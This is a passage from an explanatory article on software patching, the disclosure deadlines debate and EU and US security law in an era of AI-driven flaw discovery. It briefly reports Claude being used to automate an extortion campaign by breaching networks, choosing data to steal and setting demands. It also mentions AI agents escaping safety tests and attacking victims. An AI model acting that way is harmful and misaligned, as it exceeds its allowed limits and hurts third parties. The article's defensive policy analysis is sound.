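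Bruce Schneier warns in an essay for CSO that much older software, especially in internet-connected devices, has no dedicated security team, and that some of it can't be patched at all. He is also less confident that AI can repair flaws as easily as it finds them, because a repair often needs broader testing and an understanding of the whole system. If that is right, the number of known flaws will grow faster than the number of good patches, and operators will have to protect more systems by other means.

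Schneier notes that makers currently control the pace of patching, and that software licences would have to change before operators could use AI to write their own patches. Changing them would raise difficult questions about compatibility and liability. For example, if a hospital's own patch crashed a scanner, the scanner's maker would be unlikely to want to pay for the damage.

Small organisations are in the weakest position. They can't make a large software company work faster, and many have nobody whose main job is security. Moody's analysts expect AI to make small and mid-sized companies more worthwhile targets, because each attack costs less.

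Dash (2026), in *Y2K 2.0*, predicts that the harder a system is to upgrade, the more likely its owner is to resist or try to pass the responsibility to someone else. Passing it on can be sensible for a school with one technician, since a competent provider will usually patch faster. But the ENISA survey suggests that the school should have a patching deadline written into the contract and ask for regular proof that the provider meets it.

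### The AI companies' part

AI companies supply some of the models that attackers use, and they can sometimes stop those attackers. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that it had disrupted an attacker who used Claude to automate a whole extortion operation. According to Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025), Claude explored and broke into networks, chose which data to steal and worked out how much money to demand.

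This kind of control doesn't apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) says that the PaperCut attacker used a cheap open-weight model rather than a leading American one. The UK's AI Security Institute, in an estimate cited by Moody's, puts open-weight models four to seven months behind the best models in hacking ability, down from six to ten. Restrictions on a new model may therefore give defenders about half a year to prepare, which helps only if they patch in that time.

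Attackers also steal access to paid models. Matthews reported that some break into companies' cloud accounts to run AI systems there, and that Google knew of victims with more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day. The AI company sees only a paying customer with an unusually large workload. The AI company could set spending limits and raise an alarm, and the customer could protect its login details better.

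No criminal chose the targets when AI agents got out of safety tests. The company running the test is therefore plainly responsible for letting the agent out, even if the victim had left an old flaw unpatched.

AI companies also influence who gets to fix flaws first. They decide which organisations may try their strongest models before release. Dash objects to this and would rather have public servants decide. Anthropic gave early access to large makers such as Google, Microsoft and Apple. That choice is easy to defend, because a fix to Windows or Chrome reaches millions of customers who update, but it does little for a small maker of hospital software or the hospitals that depend on it.

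### The argument over 90 days

Before a patch exists, the software's maker and whoever found the flaw bear most of the responsibility. The finder usually reports the flaw privately and gives the maker up to 90 days to release a patch before publishing the details, a practice that Google's Project Zero research team made popular. The deadline is a compromise, because a maker without one could ignore the report for years, while publishing the details immediately would let attackers learn of the flaw before customers could fix it.

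Himanshu Anand, the Cloudflare analyst behind the React test, argues that AI has undermined four assumptions behind the custom. The Decoder sets them out with Anand's evidence.

| Assumption | Anand's evidence against it |
|---|---|
| The finder is probably the only person who knows | Anand was the eleventh person in six weeks to report a flaw in an online shop |
| Anyone else who finds the flaw will take their time | Staff who sort such reports see waves of near-identical ones within days |
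| The maker has a head start | Outsiders broke the Dirty Frag secrecy agreement within hours, before any Linux distribution had a patch |
| Attackers need days or weeks to work from a patch | The React exploit took 30 minutes |

Eleven reports in six weeks is roughly one every four days. At that pace, about a dozen more people would report the flaw by day 90, and nobody knows how many others would find it and not report it. But this was a single flaw, and it let customers buy things for free, which many people would think to look for. A second person might never find an obscure flaw in a file format.

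Anand wants software makers to treat critical flaws as emergencies as soon as they receive a report, people who find flaws to push for shorter deadlines, and administrators to install patches without waiting for the monthly maintenance window.

jericho.blog's *vulnerability embargos are dead* (2026) disputes how much has changed. It argues that people have always broken disclosure embargoes (agreements to keep a flaw secret until a set date), and that someone else could always find the same flaw and publish first. But it accepts that this risk is now much greater, and says only that embargoes "can work". The disagreement is therefore mostly about how often secrecy will fail.

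Shorter deadlines also have drawbacks. If a maker needs 45 days to fix a complicated flaw and the finder publishes on day 30, customers spend 15 days with a public flaw and no patch. A rushed maker might meet the deadline with a patch that doesn't work, as happened at PaperCut, and then every customer has to patch twice. Anand's evidence is strongest for flaws that are easy to find and fix, and makers have little excuse for taking three months to fix those.

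The fourth assumption in the table concerns customers more than makers. If attackers can build an exploit from a patch within an hour, halving the maker's deadline doesn't give customers more time to install the patch. They may even have less time overall, because patches will arrive faster.

Some parts of the industry already work to much shorter limits. On the mailing lists where open-source developers coordinate security fixes, the longest acceptable embargo is 14 days, according to Dahlman (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*. An article summarised in Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes that governments, makers and infrastructure operators coordinate large-scale patching nationally and internationally. That could help with the rare flaw that affects everybody, but governments seem unlikely to keep up with the thousands of ordinary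 ones.

### Open-source fixes that attackers see first

Even 14 days may be too long for open-source software, where a fix often appears in the public code before users get an update. Anil Madhavapeddy's website received probes ten minutes after OCaml's maintainers shared a fix. He also tried finding the exploit with AI agents, and reports that they could do it from a rough idea of the flaw, well before the public patch (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*).

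Hiding the fix therefore only partly solves the problem. Maintainers can write it in private and publish the code and the update together, but fewer people will review it, and a stray remark about which component has a problem may be enough for an attacker to find the flaw. Writing and releasing the fix within hours would be safer, but many maintainers are volunteers with other jobs. Dash says they are already overwhelmed by worthless AI-written contributions, which they have to sort through to find the real security fixes.

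Ezra and Zhang report that details of the October 2026 PHP flaws leaked early and that exploit attempts reached Amazon's decoy servers 12 hours before the fix. Nobody could reasonably blame an operator for a break-in during those hours, because there was no patch to install. The companies that build profitable products on PHP could do more to prevent the next leak, for instance by paying people to handle security reports.

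### What the law requires

The EU now has the clearest duties for makers. Since 11 September 2026, its Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of "products with digital elements", which include most commercial software and connected devices, to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents through a single platform. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, a maker must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. It must also tell affected users.

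The reporting duty doesn't set a deadline for the maker to produce the patch. The Act's main requirements, due to apply from 11 December 2027, will oblige makers to fix vulnerabilities "without delay" and, where technically feasible, release security fixes separately from new features. Makers will normally have to support a product for at least five years. The maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act doesn't cover volunteers who develop open-source software without a commercial purpose, but a company that builds their code into a product it sells is responsible for the whole product.

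For operators, the main EU law is NIS2, a directive on the security of important organisations in sectors such as energy, health and transport. It requires them to manage vulnerabilities but sets no general patching deadline in days. More detailed EU rules from 2024 require cloud companies, managed IT providers and some other businesses to test security patches and then install them "within a reasonable time". These businesses may skip a patch if it would do more harm than good, provided they record why. Many of the providers in ENISA's survey would struggle to justify three months as a reasonable time to install a critical patch on a critical system.

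In the United States, CISA's three-day deadline binds only federal civilian agencies, but a private company can still pay heavily for a missed patch. Equifax, a credit-reporting company, learned in March 2017 of a critical flaw in Apache Struts, software it used on its website. According to the Federal Trade Commission, Equifax's security team ordered staff to patch every vulnerable system within 48 hours, but nobody checked that they had. Attackers used the flaw to steal data on about 147 million people. In 2019 Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million to settle with federal and state authorities, so no court decided how quickly it should have patched.

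Suppliers can be fined too. In March 2025, the UK's data protection regulator fined Advanced, which supplies software to the National Health Service, £3.07 million after a ransomware attack. The regulator criticised Advanced's patch management, among other failings, though the attackers got in through an account that lacked a second login check. A company's patching record can count against it even when a missing patch didn't cause the breach.

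The EU's new Product Liability Directive also changes the rules on compensation. It treats software as a product, and member states must apply it from 9 December 2026 to products sold from then on. People can claim for injury, damaged property or lost personal data, and a maker may be liable if the harm resulted from its failure to supply a necessary security update. The directive's preamble makes an exception where the maker supplied the update but the owner didn't install it.
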